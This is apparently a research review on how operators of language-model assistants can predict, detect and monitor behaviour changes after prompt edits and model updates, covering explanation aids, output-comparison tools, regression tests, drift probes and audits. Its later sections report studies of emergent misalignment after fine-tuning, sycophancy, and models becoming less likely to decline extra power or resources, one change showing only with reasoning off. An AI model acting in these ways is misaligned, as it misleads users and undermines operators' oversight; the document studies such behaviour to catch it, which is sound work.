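People who understand a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers made AIs in a strategy game fail under particular conditions. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who knew this could lure enemies out of that area. The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI might work better with people than a more capable one with complex behaviour.

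According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few earlier studies had compared how different error patterns affect people working with AI. If the results from these games carry over to language models, a model's responses to prompt edits will be especially hard to learn, because they can depend on combinations of many words, as Qin and colleagues found, and they vary between runs. Bansal and colleagues' participants also learned the correct answer immediately after every round, whereas the shop's employee may never find out what an edit did.

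### Does the knowledge last?

In studies of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, experience changed drivers' initial beliefs about the system. In *Effects preliminary information about adaptive cruise control trust and mental model*, researchers gave 51 drivers one of three descriptions of such a system. One listed all its potential failures, one left them out and one was wrong. A thesis on in-vehicle automation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that incorrect and incomplete mental models became more realistic with experience. But the more drivers had to revise their beliefs, the less they trusted the system. An idealised description raised trust only at first, and unexpected limitations then steadily reduced it. The thesis concludes that trial and error is not enough without accompanying information.

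Experience can correct people's beliefs only about situations they encounter. Drivers who have read that the system may fail in a rare situation, but have never encountered it, get no reminder and may forget the warning. Operators could likewise forget warnings about rare faults, especially after months without an incident. Occasional practice on such cases might help, as long as the system still fails on them.

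#### When the system changes

An update can make what people know about a system's mistakes out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that a more accurate system can make its users less successful if it gets different kinds of questions wrong. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and all 20 mistakes are about sale items. The employee knows this and corrects those answers, so no mistakes reach customers. A new version answers 90 questions correctly, including all those about sale items, but gets ten delivery dates wrong. The employee still checks only the answers about sale items, so all ten mistakes reach customers.

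One measure of compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

Compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In this example, it is 70/80, or 87.5%. Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains. They propose adding a penalty for new errors during training, so that a developer minimises:

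Total error + λ × new errors

Here λ is the weight that the developer gives to compatibility. With a larger λ, more of what users have learned about the system stays true after an update, but the system may be less accurate. Operators can't set λ for a model they rent from another company. They can only ask what has changed or compare the old and new versions themselves.

None of these experiments tested whether onboarding still helps after an update. Camuffo and colleagues found that two versions of Claude mostly disagreed on one question, which suggests that detailed rules could quickly become outdated, though general lessons should last longer. Mozannar and colleagues generated their teaching material automatically, so a company could produce a new course after an update, but it might need new data on how people work with the new version.

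| What an operator learns | Likely value after a model update | Evidence that training people works |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes can matter | Stays true | No trial found |
| Where this system fails | May become wrong and misleading | Mixed: a gain on road images, none with GPT-3.5, half of participants missed the rules in the 2021 study |
| How to predict the effect of an edit | Depends on how similarly the versions respond | No trial with people found |
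| To test edits before release | Stays useful | No trial found |

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the human oversight of high-risk systems, requires some of this knowledge. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls this postponement the most consequential change. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

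Article 4, on AI literacy, applies more widely and remains in force in a revised form. It requires companies that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf. According to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of competence. A customer-support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to support its employee's AI literacy but would not have to meet the requirements of Article 14.

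Neither article explicitly requires anyone to predict the effect of a configuration change. Article 14 requires understanding a system's limitations, which could reasonably include knowing that a small edit might alter its behaviour. It also requires detecting unexpected performance, which takes some idea of what to expect. But the shop could probably meet its literacy duty with a general course on the uses and risks of AI that never mentions system prompts.

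## Do explanations and displays help?

Courses prepare operators in advance, and a model update can make what they learned outdated. Explanations and displays can instead inform operators about the current system while they work. Several such aids have made people more accurate at some task, but none of the studies below tested how well people predict the effect of editing a system prompt.

### A model's explanations of its own answers

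Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a refund and explains that the customer bought the item 34 days ago. If the employee can correctly predict from this that a customer at 29 days would get the refund, the explanation is useful. "I followed the shop's policy" would fit either decision, so it helps to predict nothing. Researchers measure usefulness as a difference:

Usefulness = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

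An explanation can be useful in this sense without being faithful, that is, without accurately describing the process that produced the answer. Earlier research casts doubt on whether models' explanations are faithful, so Hong and Roth asked whether they are useful anyway. In their counterfactual simulation test with 28 volunteers, GPT-4 wrote some of the explanations as step-by-step reasoning and others as justifications after it had answered.

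With explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, although mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The results varied with the type of follow-up, with 100 questions of each type:

| How the follow-up differed | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
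| Changed a quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Hong and Roth overstate their results when they conclude that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy. The overall gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The study also had no group that answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the questions may have contributed to the gains in accuracy and confidence.

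The results are most worrying for questions that reversed an assumption. One example turns "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" into a question about a France with a president instead of a king. Participants' first predictions on this type were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They evidently had a wrong idea of how such a change affects GPT-4's answers, and the explanations barely corrected it.

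Participants' written reasons suggest why. One explanation applied "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed a condition, so the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still think that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. Explanations helped more when they already stated the criterion that the follow-up depended on. An operator's edits often change the conditions. If the employee adds a rule for customers without receipts, the assistant's earlier explanations may be of little use because they were all written for customers with receipts.

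Hong and Roth ran the same kind of test with AI judges instead of people. Explanations from three models raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The weaker judge had more room to improve, since without explanations it scored only 40.5% on questions with added facts. On the questions that people also answered, an AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match 50% of the time. A company that tested its explanations on AI judges could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help its customers.

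### A live display of internal scores

In their 2026 trial, Karny and colleagues tried to help people by showing them a model's internal scores for six traits. Their earlier chart, which stayed the same throughout a chat, had made no measurable difference to how people revised their prompts. The new trial compared a similar static chart with one that updated as the conversation went on.

All 246 participants completed two sessions, one with the assistant and one with the role-playing character. Nobody saw a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers assigned participants at random to three conditions:

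- The 81 people in the control group saw only a list of the traits and their definitions.
- Another 85 saw a static display, a circular chart of the scores computed from the system prompt alone.
- The remaining 80 saw a live display. It updated the chart after every message, plotted the history of one trait, and added a note to the chat naming the trait that had moved most.

In the first session, talking to the chatbot didn't make people's ratings more accurate. The average error, measured against the scores from the system prompt, rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Errors after the chat were about as large (0.64 and 0.69) when the researchers compared the ratings with the average score over the conversation.

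In the second session, people with either display made smaller errors than the control group. After the chat, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations against the average score (d = −0.36, p = 0.008). If errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display would beat a random person without one about 60% of the time. The spread of errors in the first session implies a gain of roughly 0.06, compared with a typical error of 0.65. That is like moving every rating a little over half a point closer to the score on the scale from −10 to +10. (The paper also gives 0.33 as the average error of people with displays, which is hard to reconcile with effects of this size.)

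The live display produced a further gain over the static one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037), but only when participants' ratings were compared with the average score. The difference was not significant when ratings were compared with the scores at the start or end of the conversation. Karny and colleagues had reason to treat the average as their main measure, because participants gave the rating after the whole chat. Still, one significant result among three is modest support, and the researchers recommend that replications preregister their hypotheses. The displays helped mostly with the role-playing character, whose scores changed more from message to message.

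The control group became more confident without becoming more accurate. Its members' ratings of their own ability to predict the model rose by 0.41 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), and their trust rose by 0.27 (p = 0.014). The groups with displays showed no such increase, which Karny and colleagues interpret as a sign that displays curb overconfidence. That may be right, but the paper reports no direct comparison of the changes, and a significant rise in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ.

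### Did participants learn anything, or read the answer?

Before the second chat, people with a display rated the traits while looking at a chart of the scores computed from the system prompt. Their ratings were graded against those same scores, so the gain, the largest in the trial (d = −0.49), mainly shows that people can read a chart. Karny and colleagues also treat this result chiefly as a check on comprehension.

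The researchers argue that participants could not simply read the answers for the after-chat ratings off the chart, because they had to judge the whole interaction and no single reading showed that. This is only partly convincing. The instructions did not ask for an average, and the rating form appeared inside the chat page. The paper doesn't mention hiding the display first. People with the live display could also look at a trait's history and estimate its average by eye. But participants clearly didn't just copy the chart, or their errors would have been much smaller.

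P229, who had the live display, expected the assistant to be empathetic and rated it +0.4 before the chat, on the rescaled range from −1 to +1. P229 then watched the scores to see which questions about politics and retirement savings "made them swing the most", and finished with a rating of −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46. It is hard to tell whether P229 had learned how the model reacts to such questions or simply remembered the chart.

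A third session without any display would have helped distinguish the two. If the displays had taught people something about the model, those who had used them would have predicted the effects of a new prompt better than the control group. To test understanding of sensitivity specifically, the researchers could have asked participants before each message which trait it would change most, since the live display already calculated the answer.

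The trial also judges accuracy against scores from inside the model, and its results give reason to doubt those scores. If the scores measured what readers can see, ten minutes of reading replies should have made ratings more accurate, but it made them less accurate. P224, whose chatbot's replies read as kind, was among the least accurate participants. On the sixth turn, the display had shown a sharp fall in empathy that someone reading the reply would hardly have suspected.

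Another case supports the scores. P146's static display showed slight empathy, but P146, relying on the text, found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. That rating was close to the hidden internal score, which had fallen to −0.65 after P146 changed the subject to personal finance and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. The two cases show that the scores sometimes match what a reader notices, but not how often.

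The scores also respond much more to some traits than to others. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages written to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages written to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the model hardly became more sycophantic or the score did not reflect the change. In the second case, such a display would give little warning to an operator worried about undue refunds, which result partly from giving in to customers.

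### Comparing outputs before and after a change

Operators can compare replies directly instead of interpreting internal scores. *What's the Difference?* describes Spotlight, a tool that collects many outputs from each of two prompts or models. An algorithm then searches for sets of words that are more common in one batch than chance would explain, and the user sees a short list of these words beside the texts.

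Some of the differences Spotlight found would be hard to anticipate. When the researchers asked Llama 2 for a story about a doctor, 73% of the doctors were women. When they named the doctor "Dr. Smith", 99% were men, and Spotlight listed "he" among the words that had become more common. In another comparison, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini the same prompt. The doctor had oatmeal for breakfast in 61% of GPT-4o-mini's stories and in none of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

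The researchers tested the word lists on 50 online participants, most of whom had never worked on improving a prompt, and excluded three. Each participant compared two groups of ten short texts and described any general differences. The doctor's gender differed in one task, while the other used texts about a harvest in which only the crops differed systematically.

Without the word list, fewer than 60% of participants noticed the difference in gender and only 25% noticed the difference in crops. With the list, significantly more noticed, and they took less time on average. However, the list for the second task consisted of "maize" and "beans", so it almost stated the answer. More surprisingly, some participants still missed the difference.

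The lists did much less to stop people from seeing differences that weren't there. In the harvest task, 54% of participants without a list reported a false difference, such as farm size or the use of machinery, compared with 43% of those with one. The groups were so small that this reduction could be due to chance. An employee who compares ten old replies with ten new ones may overlook a real change and blame the edit for an imaginary one. The participants knew that the list contained words that differed, but not that it covered every real difference. Telling them that it did might have reduced the false reports.

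Participants found the task easier with the lists, but their confidence did not rise significantly. GPT-4's explanations, by contrast, raised confidence sharply but barely improved accuracy.

A word list can't reveal every kind of shift. In a test with planted differences, the algorithm missed a rise in male doctors from 50% to 60% but detected larger rises. It detected a rise to 80% with 50 texts per group, but not with ten. It would probably detect that the shop's assistant had stopped mentioning the 30-day limit, because the same few words would disappear from many replies. It might miss promises of refunds that customers weren't due if the assistant phrased each one differently.

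#### Many outputs in one view

For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 13 researchers who use language models. The interviewees knew that a single output can mislead, and often sampled five to ten to see what a prompt tends to produce. One had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. Another described the problem that an output from one model "could have also come from model B". Even experienced users had no good way to read so many outputs.

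Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges the outputs into a graph. Each output is a path from left to right, and paths run together where the wording matches and split where it differs. Colours show which prompt an output came from. The graph can also show that a change had no interesting effect. When the researchers asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it named Zeus every time and varied only the phrasing. An operator who had raised the temperature to get different gods would see at once that it hadn't worked.

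Online participants who played the part of game designers compared the graph with a plain list of the same outputs:

| Task | Difference in accuracy, graph minus list | People compared |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two batches is more varied | +12 points | 36 |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | −5.7 points | 26 |
| Identify differences between 20 outputs from each of two prompts | −10 points | 40 |

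All three differences are statistically significant. For the first, however, Reif and colleagues counted the batch with the higher temperature as more varied without measuring its variety. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so the answer they scored as correct may sometimes have been wrong. The third task is closest to an operator's. Participants had to say, for example, which prompt's outputs mentioned a name more often or which prompt had probably produced a given sentence, and they did better with the plain list.

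People favoured the graph for understanding the range of outputs in all three tasks, even though it made them less accurate in two of them. Their overall preferences were more divided, and most liked the idea of combining the graph with the list.

Both views show many outputs, so the experiments can't measure how much people gain over seeing just one. Twenty outputs are also too few to catch rare faults, such as promising refunds that customers aren't owed, and rearranging the text on the screen can't reveal faults in outputs that nobody sampled.

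### Controls that expose their own effects

Some tools change how people give instructions. In a study of one such tool, a participant described the frustration of asking a model in words to shorten a text: "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." The participant had predicted the direction of the change but not its size, and could only try to correct it by adding more adverbs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, replaced such adverbs with controls. Their tool turns phrases in a prompt into sliders, switches and menus; "funny", for example, becomes a slider. Clicking on the slider highlights in green the words that its setting made more likely and in red the words it made less likely. A diagram also records earlier versions and their settings.

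For each possible next token x, the tool calculates how much the phrase changes its probability:

F(x) = log P(x with the phrase) − log P(x without the phrase)

The slider multiplies this effect by a number λ between 0 and 3:

log P(x at setting λ) = log P(x without the phrase) + λ · F(x)

Suppose "funny" raises the probability of the word "glitter" from 1% to 4%. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its normal effect. At λ = 2 the probability rises fourfold again, to 16%, before the tool rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

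The slider makes the effect of an adjustment more regular, which should also make it easier to predict. On a seven-step scale, moving the slider up by one raised the intensity of a trait by 0.61 steps on average, as rated by an AI judge. With the number written into the prompt instead, as in "formality: 2/7", an increase of one raised the intensity by only 0.32 steps. A person who expected a one-for-one response to the written number would have overestimated the model's sensitivity about threefold. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, so these figures are approximate.

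Twelve people who used language models daily tried to reproduce target texts with the tool and with an ordinary chat. They met an average of 3.61 of four target preferences with the tool and 3.31 with the chat (p = 0.036). But they could generate as many drafts as they liked within 15 minutes, so they could have reached the target by trial and error. The number of drafts they needed would have been a better measure of foresight. One participant learned what a slider did by first setting it to its maximum to find "where the boundary is". This is a sensible way to learn, but it doesn't show that the participant could predict the slider's effect.

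Participants also rated their understanding of how changes to the prompt affected the output much higher with the tool (6.25 out of 7) than without it (3.25). Zhang and colleagues did not test this understanding by asking participants to predict anything. They did test the highlights, and found that when the slider moved, highlighted words became more or less likely in the indicated direction 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for words without highlights. The highlights therefore contain real information, though participants may not have absorbed it. At least one participant used them to discover that two parts of a prompt conflicted, one asking for emphasis on the contributions of the work and the other for factual accuracy.

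The highlights cover one output at a time. They could show an employee which words a "friendly" slider had made more likely in a single reply, but not whether the slider had made unjustified refunds more common.

### Foresight, detection and trust

| Design | Predicting behaviour in advance | Judging or detecting behaviour afterwards | Confidence and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own explanations | Gain of 2 points, possibly chance | Not tested | Confidence rose sharply |
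| Static chart of internal scores | Closer to the scores, with the chart in view | Smaller errors than with no display | No significant rise in confidence or trust |
| Live display of internal scores | Same chart before the chat | Smaller errors than with the static chart, on one measure of three | No significant rise; rated less clear than the static chart |
| Lists of words that changed | Not tested | More real differences found | Task felt easier; no significant rise in confidence |
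| Graph of many outputs, compared with a list | Not tested | Better for variety, worse for specific differences | Preferred for understanding even where it was less accurate |
| Sliders with highlighted effects | Not tested | Not tested; texts closer to the target | Self-rated understanding rose sharply |

Nobody has shown that any of these designs helps people predict the effects of an edit. The chart of internal scores comes closest because it is ready before the model writes anything. An operator could compute it for the old and new system prompts and compare the two to see the expected shift in each trait. If the chart were reliable, the operator wouldn't need to predict the shift unaided. But nobody has shown that a shift in the scores predicts a shift in what customers read.

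Word lists have the best evidence of helping people detect changes. They need outputs from the new prompt, so they can't help the employee choose which two of ten edits to try. But once the employee has run an edit, word lists can reveal a side effect that nobody thought to look for, before any customer sees it. For finding specific differences, the plain list of outputs works better alongside word lists than the graph does.

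A model's explanations are the clearest case of something that raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. The sliders may have a similar effect, since they greatly increased people's sense of understanding, but nobody tested whether people actually understood more. An employee who feels sure of an edit after reading the assistant's explanation has little more reason to skip testing it than they had before.

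## Can testing and monitoring catch what operators miss?

Operators who can't predict the effect of a change can still measure it, if they measure the behaviour that shifts. They can use some methods before making the change, some before releasing it and others afterwards. All of these methods reduce the need to predict effects, but someone still has to decide what to measure and how large a shift to tolerate.

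### Before the change: forecasts from training data

Trying out a new system prompt takes little time or compute, so forecasting its effect saves little of either. Fine-tuning takes more, and its side effects can spread far beyond the subject of the training examples, as in emergent misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues had AI systems predict such side effects from the training examples alone, for 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. They held back the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for the final test, so the forecasters had to generalise to stronger models and new data.

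Leading models did badly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. On questions where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.653 (a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5). Models that forecast their own behaviour after fine-tuning scored 0.448.

A forecaster that combined four signals reached 0.801:

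- The base rate, α, is how often the failure became more common in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- The corruption score, γ, rates how coherently the examples push a model towards the failure. One AI model searches the dataset and writes a report, and another scores the report.
- The spillover score, B, is the highest corruption score for any of the failures, and reflects how strongly the examples encourage misbehaviour in general.
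- The starting rate, b, is how often the model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability p, with weights w fitted to the earlier runs:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

Chen and colleagues report that the fitted equation's assessment of the data depends almost entirely on B. B is the same for every failure, so the forecaster is probably better at recognising a risky dataset than at predicting whether it will produce flattery or deception. The 426 test questions also come from only 27 fine-tuned models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests, although other random splits of the data gave similar scores.

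The forecaster was right on 69.7% of the balanced questions. If the failure becomes more common in 22 of 100 cases, as in the test set, and the forecaster is right 70% of the time both in those cases and in the other 78, it would give about 15 correct warnings and 23 false ones. About 40% of its warnings would be correct, and the failure would become more common in about 11% of the cases without a warning. That would be accurate enough for deciding which datasets to inspect first, but not for approving a dataset without testing it.

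A more basic limitation is that the test is multiple choice. In one question, a financial adviser proposes to put their entire savings into high-risk investments, and the model counts as sycophantic if it picks the one answer out of four that praises the idea. The shop's assistant writes its own replies instead of choosing from a list, so it may behave differently than the test suggests.

### Before release: a regression test for a system that varies

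A regression test runs a fixed set of cases before and after a change. In ordinary software, one newly failed case shows that something has broken. A language model can fail a case by chance, so the test has to compare failure rates.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test that accounts for this variation. The test measures whether a model declines offers of more power or resources than it needs. Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model paraphrase each in six ways. Each version of the tested model answered all 180 paraphrases twice. The test compares two versions on each paraphrase, but treats the 30 questions as the independent units because six wordings of one question tend to get similar answers.

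The smallest shift that such a test can detect 80% of the time is:

Minimum detectable shift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. With Kaplan's 30 questions, the smallest detectable shift was about three percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. It was about 8 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the desired answer about 63% of the time. A result of "no significant change" is therefore of little use to an operator who doesn't know how large a shift the test could have missed.

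#### Which shifts count?

A large enough test will detect shifts too small to matter. Chen and colleagues found that with 200 questions, a shift of half a percentage point could be statistically significant. They calculate their allowance for ordinary drift from six harmless fine-tuning runs, separately for each model and failure:

Threshold = μ + Kσ

Here μ is the average shift in those runs, σ is their standard deviation, and K is a multiplier chosen to keep false alarms at or below 5%. The shop's employee could adapt this by rewording the system prompt in six ways that should make no difference. If the rate of undue refund promises rose by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point, then K = 2 would give a threshold of 2.5 points. The threshold separates an edit's effect from ordinary disturbance, but it doesn't measure harm. If each undue promise is expensive, a rise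 of one point may be too much, and the employee needs a larger test to detect it.

Checking many behaviours at once also produces false alarms. Kaplan compared each of 40 versions of the models with itself, and 2 of the 40 comparisons showed a "significant" difference, as expected at the 5% level. An employee who checks 20 unaffected behaviours after an edit has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the checks are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of checks, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. Detecting the same shift then takes nearly twice as many runs. An employee who can't do that many runs could instead treat every alarm as provisional and repeat the test on new cases.

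Combining all the behaviours into one score would avoid the correction, but it can hide shifts in individual behaviours. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. *CASPER* (2026) cites an argument by Ma and colleagues for a compromise, which is to track groups of related cases in which the model should do uniformly well or badly. For the shop, refunds without a receipt could be one group and late deliveries another.

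*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler statistic, the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, such as from answering the customer to passing them to a person. It is easy to compute, but it stays at zero if the assistant starts quoting a 60-day limit instead of a 30-day one, because the outcome is still an answer.

#### Testing the configuration that will run

Kaplan also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and tested each version with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each version declined extra power or resources, compared with a version trained only on sound advice.

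| Harmful share of the training examples | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice would have passed the test. An operator who then turned reasoning off to save money would have released a model that behaved very differently from the one tested. Kaplan interprets this as a hidden change in the model's disposition, and points out that readings from its activations rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in training. However, Kaplan took those readings with reasoning off, so it is less surprising that they agree with the answers given in that mode. The advice to test both settings doesn't depend on this interpretation. The result comes from one small model that Kaplan altered on purpose, so it shows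 that this can happen but not how often.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The customer-support assistant may have mentioned the 30-day limit on returns without being told to. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified if it omits an essential requirement, so that several inconsistent behaviours would fit its wording. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all the requirements for that task.

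In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement that the prompt left out at least 98% of the time. The figure was higher for format requirements (70.7%) than for requirements that applied only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. A refund rule with exceptions is closer to a conditional requirement.

The rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the prompts didn't state the requirement. After a change of model version, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 14% less likely than the May 2024 version to mention customer-support information when the prompt hadn't asked for it. An operator who reads only the system prompt has no reason to expect such a drop, because the prompt never mentioned the behaviour.

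Writing every requirement into the prompt isn't a reliable solution. Models met requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated one, but with 19 the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt, testing all of them after each change, and putting in the prompt only those the model doesn't meet by default.

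The exact rates depend on how the researchers built the list of requirements. AI models proposed them, and each one stayed on the list if at least one of three people considered it important, so some of the losses might not matter to a real developer. The study also used older models. But it identifies a gap that is easy to overlook. If a team derives its tests from its system prompt, it will leave out the behaviours that are most likely to regress.

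### How much testing do teams do?

Informal testing is common. In a survey of 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% had judged models by trying their own prompts, a practice known as vibe-testing. The volunteers came from social media and were mostly technical, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary businesses. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and found methods ranging from "vibe checks" to organised evaluation. The researchers defend informal checks as a necessary adaptation to systems whose quality is hard to define. Such checks are reasonable for judging whether a story is funny, but checking a few replies will usually miss a refund error that occurs in 5% of replies.

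More formal tests also have gaps. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source projects for AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands or editing files. The projects mostly checked basic functions and restricted risky actions, but rarely tested hostile inputs, borderline cases or failures that develop over several steps. The researchers could see only what the projects had published, and companies may test more in private.

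Some proposals would make testing a condition of release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of tests whenever the model version, the prompt template or the main documents change, then accepting the update or rolling it back. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, add a separate pass mark for each category of risk. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across versions, but the format of structured data often changed, a difference that an average over all prompts could have hidden.

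This small trial also shows that a gate can easily mislead. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues attribute to an unannounced change by the provider. But identical prompts also gave mixed results in their repeated runs, so chance is at least as plausible an explanation. Chance would also affect results under their suggested pass mark of 100% for correct formatting. A model that formats its output correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 independent runs, and the same model would fail a longer test more often.

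### After release

#### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator gives the new configuration to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad change can affect. If the operator assigns users at random, the rollout also helps show which effects come from the change, because both configurations run at the same time. If the developer updates the underlying model during the rollout, the update reaches both groups, so the difference between them still shows what the change does under the current model.

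A small first stage is likely to detect only common faults. If the shop tries a new prompt on 100 conversations, a fault that occurs in 2% of conversations has an 87% chance of appearing at least once. A fault that occurs in 0.1% has about a 10% chance. Somebody also has to recognise the fault, which didn't happen in OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

After the problems of spring 2026, Anthropic added gradual releases, waiting periods and broader evaluations to its safeguards for Claude Code. The broader evaluations would probably have stopped the length limit. The waiting periods could help with problems that take longer to appear, such as a fault that occurs only when users return to an old session.

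#### Version pinning and change logs

Many providers let customers choose a fixed model version rather than a name that always points to the latest one. This practice, called version pinning, prevents a planned upgrade from changing the system without warning. Concern about such changes grew after researchers compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. According to Chishti and colleagues, the share of the model's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. They describe this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the two versions were explicitly different, and an operator could have stayed on the March version by pinning it.

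Pinning doesn't cover the systems that run the models, which is where Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025 occurred. Operators also need a log of what was running and when. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of software-testing research, recommends recording the model version, prompt template, sampling settings, searchable documents and state of the tools. The shop's employee could use such a log to check whether anything else changed in the week of the five-word edit, though it would miss changes that the provider didn't announce.

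#### Fixed probes and alerts

Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by sending the same prompt, the letter "x", to 189 model services every hour for over four months. They requested one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from two adjacent periods of 24 samples:

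S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − āᵢ′|

Here āᵢ and āᵢ′ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −2.0 to −1.6, S is 0.3.

An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms per service each year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, slightly fewer than one per service per year. No provider confirmed any of them, though Nebius AI told the researchers that it regularly makes changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one service this way would cost $0.14 a year.

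The method is most useful as a trigger for the employee to run the regression test. In experiments on small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which few customers would notice, so an alarm alone doesn't show that the assistant has started to promise refunds. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace returned them. Operators without log probabilities can run a short set of ordinary questions on a schedule, which costs more and is less sensitive. A probe sent without the shop's system prompt will miss changes to that prompt.

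### Failures that nobody thought to measure

Fixed tests cover only the behaviours that someone has chosen to test, and choosing them requires the foresight that testing is meant to replace. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their prompts around failures they anticipated. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o had the same weakness and did not cover sycophancy.

Open-ended audits can catch some of what operators miss. The auditor, which may be an AI model, holds varied conversations with the system and looks for concerning behaviour without a fixed set of questions. Chen and colleagues used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, to test their method of removing suspect training examples. The method had done well on multiple-choice questions, but in the audits misalignment in GPT-4.1 rose by 0.09 with it and by 0.13 without filtering, a difference within the margin of error.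 Any reduction in concerning behaviour appeared only in the longest audits, which ran to 30 turns.

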